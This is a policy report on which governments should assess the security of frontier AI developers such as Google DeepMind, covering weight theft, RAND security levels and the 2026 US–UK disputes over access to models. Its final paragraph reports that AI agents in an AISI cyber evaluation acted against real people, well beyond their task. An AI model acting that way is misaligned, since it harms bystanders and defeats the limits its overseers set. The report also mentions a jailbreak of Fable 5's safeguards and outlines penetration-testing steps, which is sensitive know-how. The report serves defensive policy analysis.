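# Which state's agencies should assess the security of multinational and foreign-owned AI developers

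## What a security assessment involves and which states can claim to do it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, and many of them work across borders. Google DeepMind is based in London and has an American parent company. Mistral is French but has foreign investors. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have staff and run models abroad.

A security assessment examines how well a developer protects its model weights, code, staff and premises against theft or tampering. A government that depends on a developer's claims about protecting its models from theft may want someone else to check them. Many of the best-qualified assessors work for governments, which raises the question of which country's assessors should do it. They could come from the owner's country, a country where the developer operates, a country where it sells its models, or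 several of these together.

### Why weights are worth stealing

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Stealing them is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, gives figures for both costs. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

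States have a further motive. A rival that steals weights could erase what may be years of technological advantage, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The thief would also escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that keep a legitimate developer careful, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

That report identified no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. But RAND counted one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the leading ones of their day, citing press accounts of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The lack of publicly documented thefts is also weak evidence that spies haven't stolen weights, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had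 never become public.

Attackers can target the methods and know-how behind AI models as well as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) focuses on these methods and know-how. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. Such know-how is held in code, documents and people's heads, so an assessor who examined only the servers would miss some of the ways it can leak, such as an employee giving it away in conversation.

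### How an assessment proceeds

Assessors usually start by asking the company for its security plan, incident records, risk register, and lists of everywhere the model weights are stored and everyone who can access them. At this stage they need only documents, which they promise to keep confidential. This step is the least intrusive but also the least reliable, because it covers only what the company knows and has written down.

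Assessors next interview the security team and the researchers and engineers who handle the weights every day, to find where practice departs from written policy, such as a shared account or a copy someone made to meet a deadline. This requires staff time and some assurance that people can speak freely. The answers can be contested. In RAND's own interviews, some experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

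The assessors then study the network's design. They trace each route by which someone on the internet or at an ordinary office desk might reach the weights, which requires diagrams, system settings and often source code. A single gap can make otherwise comprehensive defences ineffective, and RAND gives the example of a second, less secure copy of the weights.

Testers then use that map to try to break in. They agree beforehand with the developer which systems they may test, when they may work and whom to call if something fails. They may start from outside the company or with an ordinary employee's laptop and password, and they record every step they manage towards the weights. A dummy file can stand in for the real weights. For developers facing serious criminals, RAND recommends a well-funded, elite outside team that has access to the design and code and also tests what a disloyal insider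 could do. For developers facing states, it also recommends deliberate attempts to extract the weights. All this requires access to live systems, and a clumsy tester can interrupt a service that millions of people use.

The rest of the assessment covers staff and premises. Assessors review how the company vets recruits and watches for insider threats, test whether they can get past doors and guards, and search rooms for unauthorised devices. RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, that gives its owner full remote control of the computer it is plugged into. These checks require access to buildings and personnel records, so someone has to be physically present in the country where the offices or data centres are located.

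The assessment produces a list of weaknesses, many of which the developer has not yet repaired. An attacker who obtained the list would be spared much of the effort of finding a way in. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights has a separate entry for flaws that have been reported but not fully fixed, and at its higher levels of protection RAND asks developers to treat the details of their own defences as sensitive. The list can also remain useful to an attacker for years. A company can change a password policy in a day, but RAND thought that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop and install.

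Giving the list to a state agency does not make it safe either. RAND names several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Each agency that keeps a copy is another place the list could be stolen from, and copies can multiply through onward disclosure, in which an agency passes information it received from a company or ally to another agency or state.

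### Testing the model instead

Capability testing examines what a model can do, such as hacking, and usually requires only a way to send the model questions and read its answers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the science ministry, recently compared the hacking skills of models whose weights anyone can download with those of models whose developers keep the weights private. Two of the downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The comparison did not test how well any developer guards its network, and the two downloadable models have no secret weights to guard.

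The distinction helps explain the disputes of 2026, most of which concerned access to models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, sorts that access by who wants it: governments, independent evaluators, and security researchers who use models to find flaws in their own systems. None of these groups is asking to inspect a developer's defences. A company can give a government early use of a model and still refuse to show it any network diagrams.

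The results of capability testing are relevant to a security assessment in one case. Some developers have safety frameworks that set the level of protection a model must receive according to how dangerous its abilities are. Capability testing then helps determine how strong the defences should be, and a security assessment helps determine whether they are that strong.

### RAND's five security levels

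The usual scale for that strength comes from RAND's 2024 work, which defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should stop. RAND also listed sample measures for each level, including testing.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Testing that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Mandatory outside reviews |
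| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Elite outside team with design and code; tests of physical entry |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Attempts to extract the weights; testers with experience of intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Search for critical flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

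A nation-state-grade attacker is one that only SL4 or SL5 security would stop. The two levels differ as much in the priority of the attacks they address as in the skill behind those attacks. SL4 addresses operations that the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 addresses the handful that a government prioritizes most. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach for any developer.

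Developers have since loosely adopted the scale in their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework that called for protection "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for several kinds of dangerous model, and found the wording vague. The developer had explained that it was adopting RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures. A goal such as stopping most professional hackers is much harder for an assessor to check than a list of controls. RAND never offered its lists as a compliance regime, though, and its experts disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

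Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended the scale to algorithmic know-how, and the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn its highest level into a standard that companies could adopt, according to the newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

A competent private firm can test for SL2 and probably for SL3. Governments have a role above that because the tester should know how intelligence agencies attack, and much of that knowledge is secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold, and RAND expected that reaching SL5 would require help from the national security community.

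### Three grounds for a claim

The home state is the state where the developer's ultimate parent company is based, and its claim rests on ownership. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Washington should treat the security of its AI laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Official policy leans the same way. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 commits the United States to protecting American intellectual property and technological advantages from foreign adversaries. There is also a practical argument. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that companies will need advice and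 support from their own state's intelligence and security agencies as they approach SL4 and SL5. The home state can give orders to the parent company, but it needs the consent of the government abroad to send inspectors into a building there.

A host state is any other state where the developer has staff, offices or data centres, and its claim rests on territory. Its courts can authorise a search of the premises, its police respond to a burglary, and its counter-intelligence service is the most likely to know which foreign spies are active nearby. However, it may see only part of the company, since the parent can keep the weights or the master keys elsewhere. A host can also be a danger itself. RAND assumes a foreign thief in its estimates, and cautions that security is much harder for a developer in a country whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations inside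 that country. A home state with such services poses the same problem.

A market state is a state or union that claims authority because the developer sells its models there or people use them there. The European Union is the main example, with powers under its AI Act to demand information and evaluate models. A market state's leverage is the threat to exclude the developer from its market. If the developer has no buildings there to inspect, the state depends on documents and whatever the developer agrees to show.

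One developer can face all three claims. For Google DeepMind, the United States is the home state, Britain is a host state, and the EU is a market state.

### The agencies that might do the work

Even after a choice of state, a government has to pick an agency, and the candidates differ in skill, legal power and interest.

Intelligence agencies with a defensive arm have the deepest knowledge of how states attack. These include the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and defends American systems, and Britain's GCHQ, whose defensive arm is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Their two roles can conflict, because a defender would want to fix a security flaw in a foreign company's network, while a spy would want to keep it open. In the United States, one person holds both roles, since the same general leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command,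 as The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reported in May 2026. The NSA is also a customer for AI models. Its deputy director said in August that it wanted "access to all the models" on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's report *Tim Kosiba*. The agency sought to test and use the models, but not to inspect the companies that make them. The June order doesn't let the NSA require such inspections either, since developers take part voluntarily and the text rules out compulsory licensing, as Infosecurity Magazine explained in *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

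Civilian institutes have less to gain from a foreign company's weaknesses, but they also have less power. AISI has over 100 technical staff but no authority to compel access. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on models with reduced safeguards. These evaluations tested the models' capabilities, which does not show that an institute could assess the security of a corporate network. CAISI is also already short of resources. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that it lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies.

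Regulators can compel companies to give them access. The EU's AI Office may also appoint independent experts to evaluate models, which could make up for some of the expertise it lacks. But RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because they would be revealing their weaknesses to a body that can penalise them.

### Permission to break in

Unlike reading documents, the break-in test is legal only with permission from whoever controls the system. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 does much the same. Enforcement may be getting stricter where AI is involved, because the June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to enter or damage computers illegally, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs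 Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A testing team that uses AI tools would therefore want written permission.

Both countries do let their own agencies, with legal authority, enter computers without the owner's consent. An agency that does so is investigating or spying, and the developer does not receive a list of problems to fix. The American exemption covers only American agencies, so it would not protect a British team testing a server in Virginia.

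A developer whose consent is needed can therefore refuse, choose among agencies or exclude the systems it least wants anyone to see. Its own consent may also not be enough. A developer that rents its servers needs the cloud company's agreement for tests that involve that company's machines, and a subsidiary may need its parent's agreement.

### The public record so far

A limited search of news coverage up to late November 2026, weighted towards American agencies, found no public report by any state agency of a full security assessment of a frontier developer. One may exist in secret, since agencies have good reason not to advertise a list of unrepaired weaknesses. The White House has been guarded even about testing models, and does not plan to publish the details of its framework for evaluating their cybersecurity risks, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity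 for AI security*. Outsiders have informed guesses instead. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, the speaker put most frontier developers somewhere between finishing SL2 and settling into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, and added that none of this was "publicly stated anywhere".

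## Google DeepMind, an American-owned developer in Britain

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, its American research group. Hassabis still leads the combined company, Google DeepMind, from London, and it builds the Gemini models. Yet The Indian Express described Britain in October 2026 as "not home to any major AI developers", which is true only if a developer's home is its owner's country.

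### What Google has promised Britain

Britain's main written arrangement with the company is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from DSIT, the science ministry that includes AISI. Hassabis signed for the company, but Britain's counterparty is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. The memorandum lasts 36 months from the last signature. It is voluntary and not legally binding, so Britain could not go to court if Google stopped cooperating.

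Much of the text has little to do with security. For example, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud plan to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, and British scientists are to get priority access to Google's research tools. In the short section on security, Google agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", exchange technical information about what such models can do, and take part in joint research. The parties don't define "priority" or say whether AISI would receive a model before its release or whether an American agency could have it first.

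No clause lets Britain examine Google's defences. Both sides commit to "secure, responsible AI development", but they do not say how this would be tested. They also agree to exchange information on "emerging security risks", but that sentence is about what frontier models can do and how they affect the world. Google offers to explore how AI could strengthen "national cyber resilience", which concerns Britain's networks, not Google's.

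A security assessment would need terms that the memorandum lacks. Its only rules on shared data concern privacy. It has no rule on who may hold a list of Google's unfixed security weaknesses, or on whether British officials may pass that list to another agency. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the two sides could add such terms without waiting for Parliament.

Google and AISI announced a separate research memorandum on the same day. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote for the company that the two organisations would share "proprietary models, data and ideas" and publish together, and that Google DeepMind had worked with AISI on testing since November 2023. The research topics they listed were monitoring a model's reasoning, models' effects on users' wellbeing, and AI's effects on the economy, though proprietary data could in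 principle include security records. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* gives a similar account, and neither announcement mentions an inspection of the company.

### The agreement with Washington

Google DeepMind signed an agreement in May 2026 with CAISI, the American testing body housed in the standards agency NIST, as did Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, CAISI may evaluate models before and after release, staff from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI had also updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

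These terms are more specific than Britain's, particularly on access before release. Classified facilities and staff from several agencies would also be useful in a security assessment. But the announcement describes only evaluating models and related research, and doesn't mention testing Google's network or staff, or entering its buildings. Google has agreed to capability testing by both governments, but neither has announced a right to assess how well the company protects its weights.

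### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. According to a timeline from the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told a reporter on 3 April that the company considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major new models. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

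In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the letter relied on commitments Google and other developers made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. The companies had promised to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes took part in testing, and Google had refused to confirm whether AISI took part. The signatories asked Google to name its testers in future and to give the testing dates.

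Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson told Nolan that its models go through checks by AISI and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The company also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release, so AISI tested Gemini 2.5 Pro when anyone could already use it.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies should share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, including "their respective home governments", which for Google means the US government. The commitments did not promise AISI access to models before release, and they gave Britain, which co-hosted the summit, no special claim on a developer led from London. Ministers could not penalise a company for breaking them. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the government expected all signatories to keep their commitments and that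 AISI was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

This dispute was about capability testing, and only part of it applies to security assessment. A host state that relies on a voluntary promise has little recourse if the company cooperates late, whatever the state wants to examine. But security assessment should start earlier, because a thief can steal weights as soon as training produces them. An assessor who arrived at release would have missed months in which the weights were already at risk.

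### AISI's testing of Gemini 4 Argon

AISI obtained Google's next flagship model at an earlier stage of its release. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first limited it to trusted cybersecurity partners because of its hacking capabilities. The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* quoted Google as saying it was "actively engaged in the U.S. government's voluntary process" for access before release. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating Argon too. AISI had not published any results by then.

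Narayan was speaking after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said Britain had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers to "retain access" to models before release. He was confident the testing would continue, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If access to a model can depend on Washington's attitude, access to the network that protects the model probably does too.

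AISI's working method would suit a security assessment. Its staff includes people from British intelligence agencies, and they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Gemini, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They give the results to the company, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. A security assessor would need the same discretion and follow-up. AISI's technical skill would carry over less well, because getting past a model's safeguards with clever questions differs from breaking into a corporate network.

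### How strongly Google says it protects the weights

Google's current policy is version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. It sets capability thresholds and recommends a security level for each, using RAND's scale.

- Security Level 2+ is for models that could cause severe harm by helping people carry out cyberattacks, build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or manipulate others on a large scale. It takes RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and a team that hunts for intruders around the clock.
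- Security Level 3 is for a model whose use has substantially accelerated AI development.
- Security Level 4 is for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Google adds that the whole industry must adopt this level.

Google therefore does not aim to protect a model from theft by state attackers merely because the model is good at hacking. It accepts that "well-resourced state actors" might want such a model, but argues that defenders could also automate their work and that stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. The question already matters for Argon. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's finding that, without mitigations, the model may be approaching the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google recommends Level 2+ for both.

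A private testing firm could probably check whether Google meets Level 2+, its present target, without any government involvement. State agencies have more to offer if the test is whether another state could steal the weights. Google could fail that test without breaking its own policy, so the assessors and the company would have to agree on a standard before starting.

The policy also lets Google proceed with less than the recommended security if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models no better. Google says its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, but doesn't say who the testers are. If a model crosses a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google aims to inform "appropriate government authorities". It doesn't specify which country's.

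A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, welcomed the higher security standard in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but criticised the limited external accountability. Google hasn't said when outside experts would be involved or what information they would get. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does have sections on independent testing of the model's biological, cyber and manipulation risks. The headings in its mitigations chapter cover training, safeguards, monitoring and trusted access, but not the theft of weights.

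The GovAI researcher also noticed that the company now calls itself "Google" in the framework, where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". The change matches the company's security arrangements, since Google DeepMind relies on what the framework calls "Google's common security infrastructure". An assessor who examined only the London operation would miss much of what protects Gemini.

### What British law can compel

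AISI cannot compel access, so the British government would need another legal power to assess Google without its agreement. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 seems the obvious candidate, because AI is one of the 17 sensitive sectors in which buyers must notify the government of certain deals. Ministers can block a deal or attach conditions to it, including security measures. They can also demand information, but only to screen deals.

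The Act does not cover Google's purchase of DeepMind, because it applies only to deals completed since 12 November 2020. It can apply to reorganisations within a corporate group, which might have included the 2023 merger with Google Brain. However, ministers normally have six months after learning of a deal to call it in for review, and Google announced that merger publicly, so the period has probably passed. The Act would become relevant if Google sold DeepMind or transferred control of important technology, since it also covers some acquisitions of intellectual property. Ministers could then make regular security assessments a condition of approval, but they cannot impose that condition without a new deal.

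Cyber-resilience law already applies to some of Google's services. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 cover large cloud providers and search engines, which Britain's data-protection regulator can inspect. If Google's cloud service and its AI research rely on the same login system, an inspector examining the cloud service might see defences that also protect the research. That is an inference from the wording of the regulations and would probably be open to challenge, since their purpose is to keep services running. The regulator also mostly supervises such firms after it has reason to suspect a problem.

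The government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to widen these rules, and the bill was still before the House of Commons in early 2026. As introduced, it extends the regulations to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' IT systems. It also lets ministers give directions to regulated companies on national security grounds. This would give Britain more authority over a Google data centre such as the one that opened at Waltham Cross, north of London, in 2025. But the bill does not regulate companies for developing frontier models, so it would not cover a London office merely because researchers there had access to Gemini's weights.

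Data-protection law gives the same regulator further powers to inspect how a company handles personal data. In 2017 the regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The trust, which was responsible for the data, had to promise improvements and commission an audit. That case concerned patients' privacy, and the regulator would find it hard to use the same powers to examine more generally whether a spy could steal a model.

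British law can therefore reach parts of the company but provides no general power to test how well the company protects its model weights. Parliament could create such a power for premises, staff and equipment in Britain. Enforcing it against Google's computers in the United States would be much harder.

### Tracing one attack through the company

Suppose, for example, that assessors want to test whether a thief who takes over one London researcher's account could copy the weights of an unreleased Gemini model.

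The testers would start in the office by checking whether a visitor could get to an unlocked laptop and whether a researcher would hand over a password. Then they would use the laptop to log in to Google's systems and see what the account could open. Next, they might try to alter the code that loads the model so that it sent a copy of the model elsewhere. Finally, they would try to read a dummy file stored alongside the weights and move it out of the data centre, to see whether anyone noticed.

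The table shows who could authorise and carry out each part. Google does not publish a full map of these systems, so the entries marked "inferred" are based on how large technology companies usually work and the general reach of British and American law.

| Component | Where it sits | Whose law applies | Who could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| London staff and premises | London | British law | NCSC, MI5's protective security advisers or a private firm, with Google's consent; an American agency would also need Britain's agreement (inferred) |
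| American data centres | United States; some probably hold Gemini's weights (inferred) | US federal and state law | NSA or a private firm, with Google's consent; a British team only by invitation (inferred) |
| Company-wide login system | Servers in several countries, run mainly from the United States (inferred) | American law for servers there, British law for equipment and testers in Britain (inferred) | Any team that Google LLC authorises; neither state could compel a test of the whole system alone (inferred) |
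| Shared code | Stored on Google's servers and readable from both countries (inferred) | Contract and trade-secret law in both countries (inferred) | Reviewers in either country, with permission from Google LLC (inferred) |

The login system and the code are the hardest parts for one country to assess alone. British testers could reach both from London, but the first server they connected to might be in Virginia, under American law. American testers could examine the servers thoroughly and still not learn whether a London employee had shared a password or was working for a foreign intelligence service. In both cases, testers would most need permission from Google LLC, with which Britain already has its memorandum.

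### British, American or joint assessment

The main argument for Britain is that the company's leadership and many of its researchers are in London, and they know things a thief could use without stealing the weights. British agencies are better placed to know which foreign spies are operating in the city and to check staff and buildings. AISI also has almost three years' experience of reporting weaknesses to Google privately. NCSC would have to lead the network testing, because AISI's experience is in testing models.

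Britain could not order Google to open its American systems to inspection. Its ministers also want other things from the company, including public-service tools and access for scientists, so they might hesitate to press for an inspection Google did not want.

The United States has authority over Google LLC and over the data centres on its territory, which probably include those where the company trains and stores its most valuable models. If an assessment found a serious flaw in the login system, US officials would deal directly with the people able to fix it. Adding a security assessment to an agreement that already provides for classified work would also be easier than negotiating a new one. However, CAISI has little public record in network security, and its leadership has been unsettled. Axios reported that its previous director was pushed out after four days. The NSA has the expertise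 but also an interest in using Google's models. An all-American assessment would still need British cooperation in London, and Britain would have no right to see the results.

A joint assessment fits this company best on technical grounds, because the attack described above begins in London and probably ends in the United States. Google LLC could sign one authorisation covering the whole route. British testers would examine the London staff and premises, American testers would examine the data centres, and a mixed team would test the login system and the code. NCSC already works closely with the NSA, which would make it easier to handle security clearances and secret information about attackers.

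The main drawback of a joint assessment is that two governments would learn about Google's unrepaired weaknesses. They could limit this by reading the full list on Google's own systems and taking away only a summary and a schedule for repairs. A joint assessment would also depend on American goodwill, which Britain could not take for granted in the autumn of 2026. If the United States refused, Britain could still assess the London staff and premises with Google's consent. That would be worth doing, since a single compromised employee may be enough to start a theft, but Britain could not establish from it whether the weights were safe.

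## Washington's limits on British testing of American models in 2026

AISI tests American models only with their developers' permission. In September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. It reportedly dropped the request in October. The dispute was about capability testing, but a home state could obstruct a security assessment in the same way.

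### The 2024 dispute over early access

Developers were slow to let Britain test their models even before the US government intervened. Several had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to work with governments on testing, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had yet to give AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, a model before its release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not go through the same exercise in every jurisdiction, and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

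The complaint about repetition would be stronger for a security assessment. Questioning a model a second time is a fairly small burden on a developer, but a second break-in test ties up its security staff, puts live systems at risk again and gives another government a list of its weaknesses. Clegg's preference for the American institute is a separate objection, which a company could hold even if a British test were no burden at all.

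Later in 2024, NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had formally agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. AISI gained access too, and tested some models jointly with the American institute. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

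### The executive order and the Commerce directive

In the executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework for early access to models. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the US government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government.

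The order does not mention Britain, AISI or any ally. It also does not define "trusted partners", so it is unclear whether sending a model to AISI for testing counts as releasing it to one. If it does, the 30-day US review comes before British testing; otherwise the order does not affect that testing. The order does not oblige developers to do anything under either reading. RUSI objected mainly that nobody outside the US government can see the threshold. It also asked whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was just the period the parties could agree on.

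Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government used a compulsory power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, meant for selected cybersecurity users. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

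Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and argued that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so Britain still had early access then. The directive, as Anthropic described it, had no exception for allied governments and would have covered AISI's staff too.

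Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept Fable 5 off the market (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. His notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement for exports and for "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States.

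Anthropic made security commitments in return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It also proposed giving its government partners more early access for testing, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes. The dispute therefore left the US government better able to examine Anthropic's future models.

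Officials also made requests without any formal instrument. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. Axios relied on one unnamed source, but OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was limiting the release at the administration's request.

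In July, two unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most capable hacking models. A White House official replied that the government gave no approvals and that participation was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. In early August, officials met the companies to finalise a review process for closed models, which their developers tightly control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details. If there is a rule about when allies may see a model, it could be in that unpublished process.

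### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, the first time this had happened with a major model, although comparable American organisations had. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic had therefore not singled Britain out, as the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received only the older Mythos 5.

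Anthropic did not explain the decision. In its launch announcement, it wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access to domestic and international partners, which suggests that it did not make the decision alone.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior official told Politico the request was made "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried.

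The claim about "every" model is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record, because AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month. Perhaps American agencies had finished testing Astra early enough for AISI to test it before the launch. If so, the policy makes AISI wait for the American agencies, which shortens its testing by some days but doesn't prevent it. AISI could still be unable to test a model before release if the developer launched it as soon as the American agencies finished.

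Some later reports, including LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, state that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed it, and Politico's report appeared more than three weeks after the model's launch.

### The October reversal and what has happened since

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the report. Narayan confirmed on 12 October that testing was under way but named only Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The reversal is less well established than the testing because, as The Indian Express noted, ministers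 had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the interruption lasted 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1, the wait was at least 40 days, counting from its launch.

AISI would not have run its most dangerous tests during much of that time anyway. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well outside their task. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its work only around 1 October, with help from NCSC, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

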